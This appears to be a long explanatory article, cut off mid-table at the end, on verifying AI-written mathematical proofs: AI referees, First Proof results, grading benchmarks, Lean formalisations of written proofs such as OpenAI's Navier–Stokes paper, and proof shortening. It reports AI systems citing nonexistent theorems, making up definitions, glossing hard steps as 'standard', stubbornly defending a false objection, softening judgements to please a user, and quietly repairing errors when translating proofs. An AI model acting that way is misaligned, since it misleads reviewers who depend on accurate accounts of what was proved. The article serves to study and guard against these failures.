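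One of their examples is a faulty solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). An early step shows that a set cannot contain both a nonzero number d and its negative, −d. A later step uses this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The error is easy to miss in a long solution but much easier to see in a block containing only the earlier result and the step that misuses it.

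When the model rewrites a proof, it might repair a gap without mentioning it and then approve the repaired version. To guard against this, Barkallah and colleagues let the model compare the blocks with the original and correct any differences. For research-level proofs, they also had it quote the original passage behind each objection so that a reviewer can confirm that the author wrote it.

The model had further tasks for research-level proofs. It first checked whether the text proved the theorem in question and not a different one. It then looked up the definitions of technical terms online, checked whether each cited result justified the way the proof used it, and searched for counterexamples.

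If a claim still looks doubtful, an AI system can formalise that claim alone. The factorisation above takes one line of Lean:

```lean
import Mathlib

example (n : ℤ) : n ^ 4 + 4 = (n ^ 2 + 2 * n + 2) * (n ^ 2 - 2 * n + 2) := by ring
```

The Lean command `ring` does the algebra and would fail if a sign were wrong. Formalising one lemma requires only the definitions that the lemma uses, so it takes far less work than translating the whole text into Lean. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) ranks numerical tests as the least trustworthy of the available checks, followed by computer algebra and then a proof assistant as the most trustworthy. A reviewer can start with the checks that take less work and save Lean for the claims on which the theorem depends.

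### What human referees found wrong with AI proofs

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that they have solved themselves but not published. OpenAI attempted the first batch in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The organisers arranged expert review for the second batch, in which four AI systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Two or three experts read each solution without knowing which system had written it.

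Using the experts' reports, the editors rated 5 solutions as essentially flawless and 12 as needing minor revisions, asked for major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. A mathematical error counted as minor only if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it and that nobody would need to review the correction. By that standard, 17 of the 39 solutions (44%) passed. The third batch, released in October, had a similar overall pass rate, but results varied widely between systems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists five systems with 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 correct solutions out of ten, a total of 23 out of 50.

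Many of the errors in the second batch were in places that a hurried reader would trust. On a geometry problem set by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quickly deduced the answer from a theorem it quoted from an earlier paper of Guth's, but that paper contains no such theorem. Another system made up a definition of the property it was supposed to prove, and cited a paper written before anyone had defined that property in the required generality. The referees found wrong or irrelevant citations in about a third of the solutions, although the systems built by academic teams had tried to check their citations.

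Simple tests exposed some other errors. One solution relied on two inequalities between lengths, areas and volumes. If you multiply every length by c, one side of each inequality is multiplied by c⁴ and the other by c⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every scale. The referees also constructed an explicit counterexample to a lemma in another solution.

A mistake in a solution about random processes was much harder to see. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as if it held everywhere, but the result holds only "almost everywhere", meaning it may fail on a set of points too small to affect any probability. The problem was difficult mainly because of this difference, and the editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find the error.

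Referees repeatedly noticed that the AI solutions explained routine steps in detail but treated the hardest ones briefly, sometimes only mentioning "standard arguments". In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, describes the same pattern. He adds that human authors tend to leave signs that a step was difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Polished AI prose may lack these signs, which gives a reviewer less help in deciding where to look. One remedy is to ask an AI referee to list every step that the text justifies only by a citation or by calling it standard.

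### Masullo's draft and OpenAI's withdrawn papers

On 20 November 2026, the day of the Alpöge–Claude proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of GRH that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. In *Hurried Announcement* (2026), Vakil wrote that his colleague Brian Conrad had been studying it for months and that it was "so far looking good". He asked people to check it quickly. About eight hours later, Torres records, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of different AI models.

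A person would have to read about two pages a minute to finish 940 pages in eight hours. The reports therefore show how quickly AI can raise objections to a long text, but someone still has to confirm that each reported problem is an error, and an author can often repair a confirmed error. Conrad may also have known about some of the problems, since Masullo was still working through his comments. *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the blog Number 10, links to *Scientific American* and reports that Conrad described the manuscript as "undergoing major revision" and not ready for experts to judge whether the method succeeds.

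The Alpöge–Claude proof had established GRH, so no one could refute Masullo's conclusion with a counterexample. An AI referee instead has to find a false lemma or a claim that does not follow from what comes before. In a text of this length, the definitions that a step uses may be hundreds of pages away from it.

The three papers that OpenAI withdrew in October had a simpler fault, a sign error. Substituting numbers often exposes a sign error, as it did in the first claim about n⁴ + 4. It may not help in a proof about abstract objects, where there is nothing to substitute, and it will not reveal two sign errors that cancel out. Three papers out of 722 is not an error rate for the collection, because Retraction Watch's count covers only the mistakes that were found, and that OpenAI accepted, in less than 24 hours. OpenAI keeps a change log with the papers, and a reader should check it before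 relying on any of them.

### How many errors AI referees find

In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think performed at gold-medal level at the IMO but was only 50% accurate at grading IMO proofs, according to a result that Barkallah and colleagues cite. They tested newer models on three collections of proofs with known errors.

| Collection | Contents | Model | Known errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
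| Hard2Verify | 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | About 90% |
| ArxivMathGradingBench | 100 research papers with 109 errors | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | About 60% |
| FirstProofGradingBench | 16 AI-written research proofs with 24 errors | GPT-5.5, one run | 66% |

ArxivMathGradingBench consists of real papers whose authors later announced a correction. The AI raised several objections per paper that did not match any announced error. Some of these may have pointed to mistakes the authors had not noticed, so the number of false alarms is unknown. A journal that rejected every paper that drew an objection would probably reject nearly all of them, so for a long paper the list of objections is more useful than a pass or a fail.

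FirstProofGradingBench comes from the second batch of First Proof and is the stricter test, because an objection counts only if it gives the right reason. When the model checked blocks separately, it found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections were right. When it read each proof as a whole, it found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections were right. Splitting a proof into claims therefore helped the model find more errors without raising the share of wrong objections.

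The collection has only three proofs without errors, too few to measure how often the AI would accept a correct proof. GPT-5.5 checked the proofs, compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports, and decided which objections matched that list. Most of the proofs were also produced with a related model, GPT-5.5 Pro. The strongest models of December 2026 are newer and probably find more errors.

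The Ramanujan Challenge gives figures for more recent models, though none was its maker's strongest. In July and August 2026, its organisers invited proofs of formulas for constants such as π and received 228 submissions. Human reviewers marked each proof as correct, partial or having major issues. Sorani and colleagues then had Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna grade 137 of the proofs. The models gave the same mark as the reviewers 66% of the time.

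The organisers also tried helping the models by having AI agents summarise the written proof and the accompanying code separately, list the problems in each, and note where the two disagreed. The models then passed fewer faulty proofs but rejected more correct ones, and their agreement with the human marks fell to 63%. For the code, agreement rose from 54% to 63%. The human reviewers had also used AI summaries and OpenAI's Codex, so their marks were not entirely independent of AI.

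### What a pass is worth

Suppose an editor receives 1,000 proofs, of which 200 are correct. An AI grader passes 90% of the correct proofs and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 180 correct proofs and 80 wrong ones pass, so a proof that passes has a 69% chance of being correct. The editor could then send those 260 proofs to a second grader with the same error rates.

| Graders | Right proofs that pass | Wrong proofs that pass | Chance that a pass is right |
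|---|---|---|---|
| One | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Two, with independent errors | 162 | 8 | 95% |
| Two, where the second passes half of the wrong proofs that the first passed | 162 | 40 | 80% |

The last row represents two graders that tend to miss the same errors. If the second missed exactly the same errors as the first, it would remove none of the 80 wrong proofs.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of submitted proofs that are right. Tao mentions the steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians receive by email. If 1% of such proofs were right, then out of 1,000 the first grader would pass 9 right proofs and 99 wrong ones, so a proof that passed would have only an 8% chance of being right. The grader would still have removed nine-tenths of the wrong proofs. This fits the role Tao foresees for AI evaluation, as a filter that saves experts'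 time but does not replace human referees.

First Proof measured a base rate of 44% for AI-written proofs of research problems. The false acceptance rate can be estimated from the Ramanujan Challenge, in which the three models gave 411 verdicts on 137 proofs. Of these verdicts, 29 (7.1%) passed a proof that the human reviewers had not marked as correct. The rate also depends on how many proofs were faulty, which the human marks put within a range. The reviewers used three marks, and the most common went to 54 proofs (39.4%). No mark went to more than 54 proofs, so each went to at least 29. Between 29 and 54 proofs were therefore correct, and between 83 and 108 were faulty. Each faulty proof received three verdicts, so the false acceptance rate was between 9% and 12%. With the AI summaries, it was between 6% and 8%.

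At First Proof's base rate, and still assuming that the grader passes 90% of right proofs, a proof that passes would then have an 85% to 89% chance of being right. If the grader passed only 65% of right proofs, the chance would still be 81% to 85%, so the false acceptance rate matters more. But this calculation combines two different sets of problems, and the errors in research proofs may be harder to find. In FirstProofGradingBench, a single run missed 34% of errors. If a wrong proof contains one error and passes whenever the grader misses it, the chance that a passed proof is right falls to about 67%.

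FirstProofGradingBench also shows that a second opinion from the same model can add little. Repeated runs raised the share of mistakes found only from 66% to 71%, whereas two runs with independent errors would have found about 88%. The repeated runs all used the same rewritten version of each proof, so they shared any fault in the rewriting. But repetition also added almost nothing when the model read the original text as a whole.

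*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes an AI system that accepts its own solution only if at least 60 of 64 checks by the same model return a usable verdict and all of those verdicts are passes. If each check independently passed 90% of correct proofs, all 64 would pass a correct proof only about once in 850 attempts. The rule is therefore workable only if the checks almost always pass correct proofs or tend to agree with one another, and the more they agree, the less each one adds. The final score came from an independent jury of models rather than the system's own checks.

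A reviewer who wants a second opinion should use a model from a different company, or a different kind of check such as a numerical test. Models from two companies may still miss some of the same errors, since they were probably trained on many of the same textbooks and papers.

### Errors that AI referees miss or invent

In the Ramanujan Challenge, 23 of the 29 false acceptances involved proofs that the human reviewers had marked as partial, and only 6 involved proofs with major issues. The models usually recognised a badly broken argument but more often accepted one with a gap. This is understandable, because a gap contains no false sentence. In one First Proof solution, for example, the author asserted that a certain relation reverses instead of proving it. To expose such a gap, a reviewer can ask the AI to write out the missing argument in full and then have that argument checked.

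A grader that works in a loop with the system writing the proofs can miss the same basic mistake in version after version. According to Barkallah and colleagues, Dang and colleagues called this problem a "cognitive well" and dealt with it by extracting individual lemmas and checking them in a fresh conversation. This helps because the model no longer sees the surrounding argument, which could make a faulty lemma look correct.

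In *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist describes how a colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to solve one of the writer's open problems. The proof ran to more than seven pages, and the writer could not keep its notation in mind. Both of them had the AI look for faults and test many examples, and it found nothing wrong. Mostly for this reason, the writer concluded that the proof was probably correct, but still preferred to find another one. When each of them gave the new proof to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, it eventually accepted the proof in both cases, but the writer's responses contained more praise and O'Donnell's contained more requests for precision. A reviewer can reduce such differences by telling the AI in advance which faults count as errors.

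AI referees also report errors that don't exist. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts checked all 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. The other three were false alarms because the judge had compared the AI's proofs with a longer human proof, which also covered a case about cubes, and had marked the missing case as an error even though the theorem did not require it. A reviewer can catch this kind of false alarm without following the proof, by comparing the objection with the theorem's statement.

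An AI's false claim about the subject is harder to detect. The set theorist Asaf Karagila asked ChatGPT to analyse a proof about the Mitchell order, which ranks certain very large infinite numbers. ChatGPT claimed that one step had a gap, and defended this by denying a standard fact about the order. It repeated the objection each time Karagila cited a relevant definition or theorem, until he reached his usage limit.

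Karagila knew enough set theory to keep disagreeing with the model, but another reviewer might have sent a sound proof back to its author. Arguing with the model is a poor test of its objection, because it may also drop a valid one to agree with its user. It is better to ask for evidence that the reviewer can check, such as numbers for which a disputed formula fails. If the AI says that a citation is wrong, it should quote the cited theorem so that the reviewer can compare the two. If it says that a step does not follow, the reviewer can ask a different system to prove that step, preferably in Lean. A successful formal proof settles the objection, provided that its statement matches the step. If the attempt fails, the step may still be true but difficult to prove, so the reviewer has to ask a specialist.

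## Matching a written proof to its formal version

When a paper comes with both a written proof and a formal one, a reviewer still has to referee the written proof even if a kernel has accepted the formal one. The code may reach the theorem by a different argument, or it may not prove the same theorem. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out that Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, so it accepts a valid formal proof whether or not that proof follows the paper's argument.

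*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) notes that people use "autoformalisation" for two different jobs. One is to find a Lean proof of a given formal statement, using the written proof as a guide. The other, which is the only one that tests the written proof, is to translate the text itself so that every definition, lemma and argument keeps its meaning.

### Why AI translators change proofs

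An AI system usually formalises a proof by drafting Lean code and revising it in response to Lean's error messages until Lean accepts it. This process doesn't compare the code with the written argument. If the written proof contains a false step, a faithful translation will never compile, so the system can only succeed by proving the theorem some other way.

Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a faulty proof of it, which claims that p has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and that this is never negative because neither factor is. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 p(x) is 1 but the product is −1. The factor x − 1 is also negative there. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which proves the theorem because a square is never negative and x + 1 ≥ 0.

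They gave the faulty proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write that argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factorisation. A faithful translation would have looked more like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

example (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have step1 : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1) ^ 2 := by sorry
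  have step2 : 0 ≤ x - 1 := by sorry
  have step3 : 0 ≤ (x + 1) ^ 2 := by sorry
  rw [step1]
  exact mul_nonneg step2 step3
```

Nobody can replace the first two `sorry` placeholders with proofs, because `step1` and `step2` are false at x = 0. This version is more useful to a reviewer than the one that compiled, because it shows exactly where the written proof goes wrong.

A translator may also replace a correct argument with a different one. The trace of a square matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and a matrix is symmetric if swapping its rows and columns leaves it unchanged. Bastounis and colleagues gave the model a correct proof that the trace of A² is never negative when A is a real symmetric matrix. The proof changes coordinates so that A becomes diagonal, and the trace of A² is then the sum of the squares of the diagonal entries. The model's Lean proof skips the change of coordinates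 and shows that the trace of A² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of A.

For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the diagonal form has entries 3 and −1, so the written proof gives 9 + 1 = 10. The Lean proof gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Both arguments are right, but the Lean proof would still have compiled if the written proof had contained a mistake in the change of coordinates.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper

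The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time, was one of the Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that it can. According to the company's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, its agents reached the result in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalise and verify it in Lean. Scientific American reported that the Lean certificate "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct. That is fair for the formal proof, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the proof in the paper differs from it in at least two places.

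Lemma 8.6 bounds the solution φ of the equation Nφ = F in terms of F, on a torus (a square with its opposite edges glued together), where N means differentiation in a fixed direction. In the paper, a bound on the first m derivatives of φ requires a bound on the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem requires a bound on the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

The Lean proof needs one more derivative than the written proof because it makes the terms of a sum smaller than convergence requires. Both proofs split F into waves, each with a frequency k. Solving the equation can multiply a wave by up to about |k|, and taking m derivatives can multiply it by another |k|ᵐ. Each bounded derivative of F cancels one factor of |k|, so with m + 4 derivatives, the wave at frequency k contributes at most about |k|⁻³. The number of frequencies of size close to r is roughly proportional to r, so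 the total behaves like the sum of r × r⁻³ = 1/r² over r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is finite. The Lean proof relies on an auxiliary result that makes each contribution as small as |k|⁻⁴, which requires m + 5 derivatives.

The paper's count works, so its bound is probably right, but Lean has confirmed only a weaker one. For a wave that oscillates 100 times across the square, the fifth derivative is about 628 times as large as the fourth, and the Lean bound grows accordingly. The formal proof needs only the weaker bound, so this difference does not affect the theorem.

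The other mismatch affects the argument as well as the bound. At one point the paper has to show that two solutions of its equations are the same. It does this partly by bounding the effect of the difference between their pressures in a shell around a large ball of radius R. Up to a constant factor, the two bounds are:

> Paper: (1/R) · [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]
>
> Lean: (B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)

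Here B measures the difference between the two velocities, and A measures how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The last terms of the two bounds agree, because (1/R) × R^(−3/4) = R^(−7/4). The other terms differ because A appears only in the Lean version. The paper bounds B in terms of A but not A in terms of B, so a reader cannot derive the paper's bound from the Lean bound. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at "almost every" moment.

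The two bounds differ because the proofs use different methods. The paper cites a known theorem about Riesz transforms, which are operators used to calculate the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof uses a more elementary fact about the same operators, together with an inequality that introduces the rate of change A. The elementary fact was probably easier to prove in Lean than the cited theorem.

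Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, but argue that OpenAI's written proof still needs ordinary peer review. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Press coverage blurred this distinction. For example, Reed (2026), writing for the news site El-Balad, treats the extra derivative as an error in the proof. OpenAI's code repository offers formalisations of the "results presented" in the paper, not necessarily of its arguments. However, Lemma 8.6 is one of those results, and its Lean version is weaker.

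How much this matters depends on what the formal proof is for. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes using autoformalisation to check quickly that a theorem is correct, and guiding the definitions and statements himself when he wants to explore the structure of a proof. A change of route does not affect the quick check, but it matters to a reader who wants to learn the paper's method or reuse one of its lemmas. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that mathematicians had begun to use Lean to time-stamp a theorem, claiming it before writing it up properly. In such cases the explanation is written later, and the formal proof does not verify it.

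### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem that they summarise by calling faithful AI autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem". The difficulty comes from unstated assumptions in ordinary prose. Suppose a textbook defines m as the smallest natural number n for which an equation involving n has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(m + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity is trivial if m exists. But if the equation is x + y = n, then x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so m does not exist and the remark has no faithful translation.

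Lean can accept a translation anyway. Its function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so the code sets m to 0 and r to 1, and the identity holds.

To avoid this mistake in every case, a translator would have to work out whether m exists for any equation an author might choose. No program can always do this for polynomial equations with nine or more unknowns, even if it could consult an oracle for the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops.

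Bastounis and colleagues use "any computational problem" in their comparison to mean any problem with a finite Solvability Complexity Index, which counts how many nested limits a computation needs. The halting problem has index 1. One can guess that a program runs forever and change the guess if it stops, so the guesses settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell when they have. The question of whether m exists has index 2, and more elaborate definitions of the same kind have index 3, 4 and so on without end.

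This is a worst-case result about a translator that must always return either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none exists. It does not apply to a translator that can ask the author to show that m exists, as a human referee would. A careful author proves that a number exists before using it, so the translator only has to translate that proof. Similarly, programmers can prove that a particular program halts, even though no algorithm can decide this for every program. The theorem also does not explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes paper, because the difference between m + 4 and m + 5 is easy to see. Bastounis and colleagues promise further work on trustworthy translators, so they evidently don't consider the project hopeless.

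Phrases in a written proof such as "the smallest", "the unique" and "the limit" assume that something exists. For each one, the reviewer can check that the formal version proves existence and does not rely on a default value.

### How often translations follow the text

One way to measure faithfulness is to plant an error and check whether the translation keeps it. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, made 2,637 small changes to competition and textbook-style problems and their solutions. For example, if a solution went from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, they might change the 14 to 16. A faithful translator should write 2x = 16 in Lean, where the step would fail.

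Most of the seven models tested restored the original number or symbol when they translated an altered proof into its formal version. Five models that were not designed to translate proofs, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept the change 6.3% of the time on average. Two specialised systems, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, kept it 41.8% and 26.1% of the time. These figures exclude translations in which neither version was recognisable. In one case the altered proof rewrote 4 as 5², and ProofBridge translated this as 4 = 2².

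The models followed changes to the theorem's statement more often than changes to its proof. On one of the two problem sets, ProofBridge kept 78.6% of changed numbers in statements but 39.4% in proofs, and Gemini kept 22.8% and 4.1%. Gui and colleagues also deleted the justification for a step and left its conclusion in place. The models usually supplied the missing reasoning, which hides the gap a reviewer would want to find.

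Newer models may do better, though GPT-6 Astra is much newer than any of the models tested and still repaired the factorisation of p(x). The prompts also asked for code that compiles, which encourages repairs, so a prompt that asks the model to preserve errors might help. A reviewer can run the same test on any translator by changing one number in the written proof and checking whether the change appears in the Lean code.

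Formal statements can also drift from their source. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports a pilot study in which this happened to 19% of an AI system's formal statements in graduate-level analysis. One example is the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. In the faithful version, some x in the set satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. If the translator swaps the order of the quantifiers, the statement becomes that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivial because x can be y. Another version omits the requirement that the set be nonempty. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements.

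Other AI systems have a mixed record of catching such errors. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta claimed in its paper to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book. In posts on the Lean community's forum, quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, Jack McCarthy said he could not find one without a fatal error, and Brian Nugent said the statements Meta's AI had proved in algebraic geometry were exactly those already in Mathlib.

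Mao and colleagues had more success by fixing the structure of a proof before trying to prove anything. Their system, Pistis, splits a written proof into sentences that each make one claim. An AI agent writes a Lean statement for each claim and leaves its proof blank, much like the example with `step1` above. Five conditions must hold:

- The sentences together make up the whole written proof.
- Each sentence makes a single claim.
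- Each formal claim and assumption means the same as its source.
- The formal claims come in the same order as the written ones.
- Each result that a sentence cites appears before the formal step that uses it.

Programs check the first, fourth and fifth conditions, and a person or an AI model judges the other two. AI agents then write the missing proofs, and software prevents them from changing the claims. If the agents fail to prove a claim, they try to prove its negation or look for a counterexample.

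Pistis found 52 gaps in 92 propositions from the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. Two were wrong citations in the English edition, one of which refers to a proposition about halving an angle where the proof halves a line. Pistis also refuted a faulty AI-written proof by showing that a supposed right angle was not one. Fourteen reviewers, who did not know which system had produced which proof, gave its translations an average of 4.52 for following the text, compared with 3.68 for an earlier set of Lean proofs of Euclid. Mao and colleagues consider perfect faithfulness unattainable because a formal proof has to fill in steps that the written one leaves out. They have tried the method only on Euclidean geometry, where the proofs are short and the vocabulary is small.

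Strict translation also produces false alarms. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks written proofs using Lean. Experts assessed the system on 137 proofs. Of the 56 that were fully correct, it marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete.

### Aligning the two proofs lemma by lemma

For a research paper, a reviewer can ask an AI system to pair each definition, lemma and numbered estimate with its closest Lean counterpart and to quote both. Bastounis and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to get a detailed account of each mismatch between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code in just over three minutes. They told the model they were worried about mistranslation, which may encourage it to find fault, so a neutral request is better. They then went through the paper and the code by hand, which they describe as delicate and very slow.

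The reviewer should record which versions of the paper and code the comparison covers. GPT-6 Astra placed the Lean version of Lemma 8.6 at lines 978–999 of its file, but Bastounis and colleagues place it at lines 1059–1080, perhaps because the model had read a different version. The reviewer can then use the dependency graph to confirm that the main theorem uses each Lean lemma in the list. Bastounis and colleagues found another version of the pressure bound that compiles with the rest of the code but is not used to prove the theorem.

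The reviewer next compares each written statement with its Lean version. *FaithSieve* (2026) gives an AI judge a checklist for this that a person could also use. The judge checks whether the Lean statement makes the same claim, about the same objects and constants, with its implications and quantifiers in the same order, and with assumptions and conclusions in the same roles. A low score on any critical point fails the pair. In a paper full of estimates, the constants and exponents deserve particular attention.

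Another check is back-translation, in which a second AI system that has not seen the paper turns each Lean statement into prose, and the reviewer compares the result with the original. A system that had seen the paper might copy its wording and hide a difference. Bastounis and colleagues object that the back-translation may be unfaithful too, so agreement between the two texts proves little. A disagreement is more useful because the reviewer can check it in the Lean code. For instance, someone who cannot follow the proof can still see the "+ 5" in the Lean version of Lemma 8.6. Some training in Lean helps, though perhaps not much is needed. Taylor says that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that AI had formalised his own papers correctly.

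The reviewer can then mark each mismatch together with what it leaves unchecked:

| Written proof | Formal proof | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² | p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1) | The theorem is true, but the written step is false |
| Trace of A² found by making A diagonal | Trace of A² found by adding the squares of all entries | The theorem is true, but Lean has not checked the change of coordinates |
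| Lemma 8.6 with m + 4 derivatives | The same bound with m + 5 | Lean confirms only a weaker lemma |
| Pressure bound that uses B alone | Pressure bound that uses A and B | Lean confirms neither the written bound nor its argument |

If a lemma's written and formal statements match, the lemma is true and later steps can rely on it, even if the written proof differs from the formal one or contains a mistake. The same holds if the formal lemma is stronger than the written one, for example because it needs fewer assumptions. If it is weaker, a person or an AI referee has to check the written argument separately. Shorter lemmas make this easier because each match leaves less of the written argument unchecked.

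## Shortening and restructuring a proof

Once a reviewer has a valid formal proof of the right statement, rewriting it is the safest task to give an AI system, because no other task has such a complete check. The reviewer runs Comparator on the new version with the same challenge file. If the system has deleted a step that the proof needed, the code won't compile. If it has changed the theorem or added an axiom, Comparator rejects the code. A failed rewrite wastes some computing time, but the reviewer still has the old proof.

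The check covers only the theorems in the challenge file. Intermediate lemmas may change or disappear, so a reviewer who relies on one should add it to the file. Anyone who has matched the old formal proof to a paper needs to repeat the comparison, because the new proof may use a different argument. There is no comparable check for a shortened written proof, so somebody has to referee it as a new text.

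### Removing what the proof never uses

The simplest method doesn't need a language model. Here is the earlier proof about n² − 1 with two useless lines added:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem eight_dvd (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ n ^ 2 := sq_nonneg n
  have h2 : 0 ≤ n ^ 2 + 1 := by linarith
  obtain ⟨k, rfl⟩ := h
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := Int.even_mul_succ_self k
  exact ⟨m, by linear_combination 4 * hm⟩
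```

No later step uses `h2`, so a program can delete it. Then nothing uses `h1` either, and a second pass can delete it too. The simplify_theorems tool in Axiom's AXLE service works this way. According to Xin and colleagues, it removes commands that Lean's linters (programs that flag wasteful code) report as unused or unreachable, along with intermediate facts that no later step mentions. It repeats this until it finds nothing more to remove, and if a pass causes an error, it restores the previous version.

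Pruning takes little effort, but it rarely shortens a proof by much. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski et al., 2025) reports that a similar linter shortened two sets of AI-written proofs by an average of 9.2% and 7.4%. Volunteers in a project called rh-trim found at most about 8% to delete from the Alpöge–Claude proof, and their pruned version never compiled, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. They also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including theories that Mathlib lacked. Pruning cannot remove a long-winded lemma if another part of the proof uses it.

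### Models that rewrite proofs

To shorten a proof further, a system has to find new proofs of the same facts. Riyaz Ahuja and colleagues built an early system that does this, ImProver, in 2024. It shows OpenAI's GPT-4o what remains to be proved after each step, gives it related material, and has Lean check the rewritten proof. Gu and colleagues say that this approach can shorten human-written proofs but does poorly on the much longer ones that AI systems produce. They tested GPT-4o on AI-written proofs and kept the best of 32 attempts at each. Proofs shrank by an average of 48% on miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, but only 18% on PutnamBench, a collection of harder problems from an American university competition. The linter alone accounted for 7 of those 18 percentage points. Showing GPT-4o what remained to be proved after each step did not help.

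AI-written proofs are so long because developers usually reward their models only for correctness. One system, Seed-Prover, wrote 4,357 lines of Lean for the first problem of the 2025 IMO, about 16 times as much text as the written proof. Gu and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to shorten such proofs. They had no ready-made pairs of long and short proofs to train it on, so they had the model produce its own:

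1. They started with 145,000 theorems and an AI-written proof of each.
2. The model wrote four new versions of every proof.
3. Lean rejected the invalid versions, and the shortest valid one went forward.
4. The model trained on the pairs in which the new proof was at least 20% shorter.
5. The next round started from the shortened proofs.

A second version of the model used reinforcement learning. Its reward was the fraction of the proof's length that it removed, or zero if the new proof was invalid.

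The model shortens a proof by writing many versions, keeping the shortest valid one and repeating the process from there. After eight rounds and 2,432 attempts per proof, the average length fell from 334 to 75 tokens (words and symbols of Lean code) for 194 miniF2F proofs, and from 1,468 to 811 for 75 PutnamBench proofs. Gu and colleagues report reductions of 87% and 57%, which are averages of the percentage reductions for each proof. Total length fell less, by about 78% and 45%, because short proofs shrank by the largest percentages.

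In one experiment, Lean rejected 37% of the model's rewrites of miniF2F proofs and 73% of its rewrites of PutnamBench proofs. Gu and colleagues asked a larger model to repair the rejected rewrites, but most of the repaired proofs were longer than the originals.

They also shortened Seed-Prover's proofs of four IMO problems. The longest went from 36,478 tokens to 20,506, and each of the other three shrank by about half. Each problem took roughly 3,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The model worked on one lemma at a time and left the lemmas' statements unchanged, so it could not reorganise the proof. Gu and colleagues used SafeVerify, a checker similar to Comparator, to confirm that the new code proved the original theorems. This is a sensible precaution with any system that searches for short proofs, because an invalid proof that Lean accepts may well be shorter than a valid one.

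### Several goals at once

Most of the shortened proofs also compiled faster, but some became much slower because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a brute-force check of many cases. *Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats length, compile time and compatibility with different versions of Lean as separate goals.

Their system gives an ordinary language model access to a library of 9,237 rewriting strategies, which they extracted from more than 200,000 pairs of long and short proofs. Each entry explains when and how to use a strategy, with an example, and lists the compile time it typically saves and the Lean versions it works with. The system looks up strategies that suit the proof, plans a series of edits and makes them one by one, using Lean's error messages to fix those that fail. If the user wants a proof that compiles quickly, the system ranks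 suitable strategies by the time they save.

| Proofs tested | Original author | ProofOptimizer | Lean Refactor |
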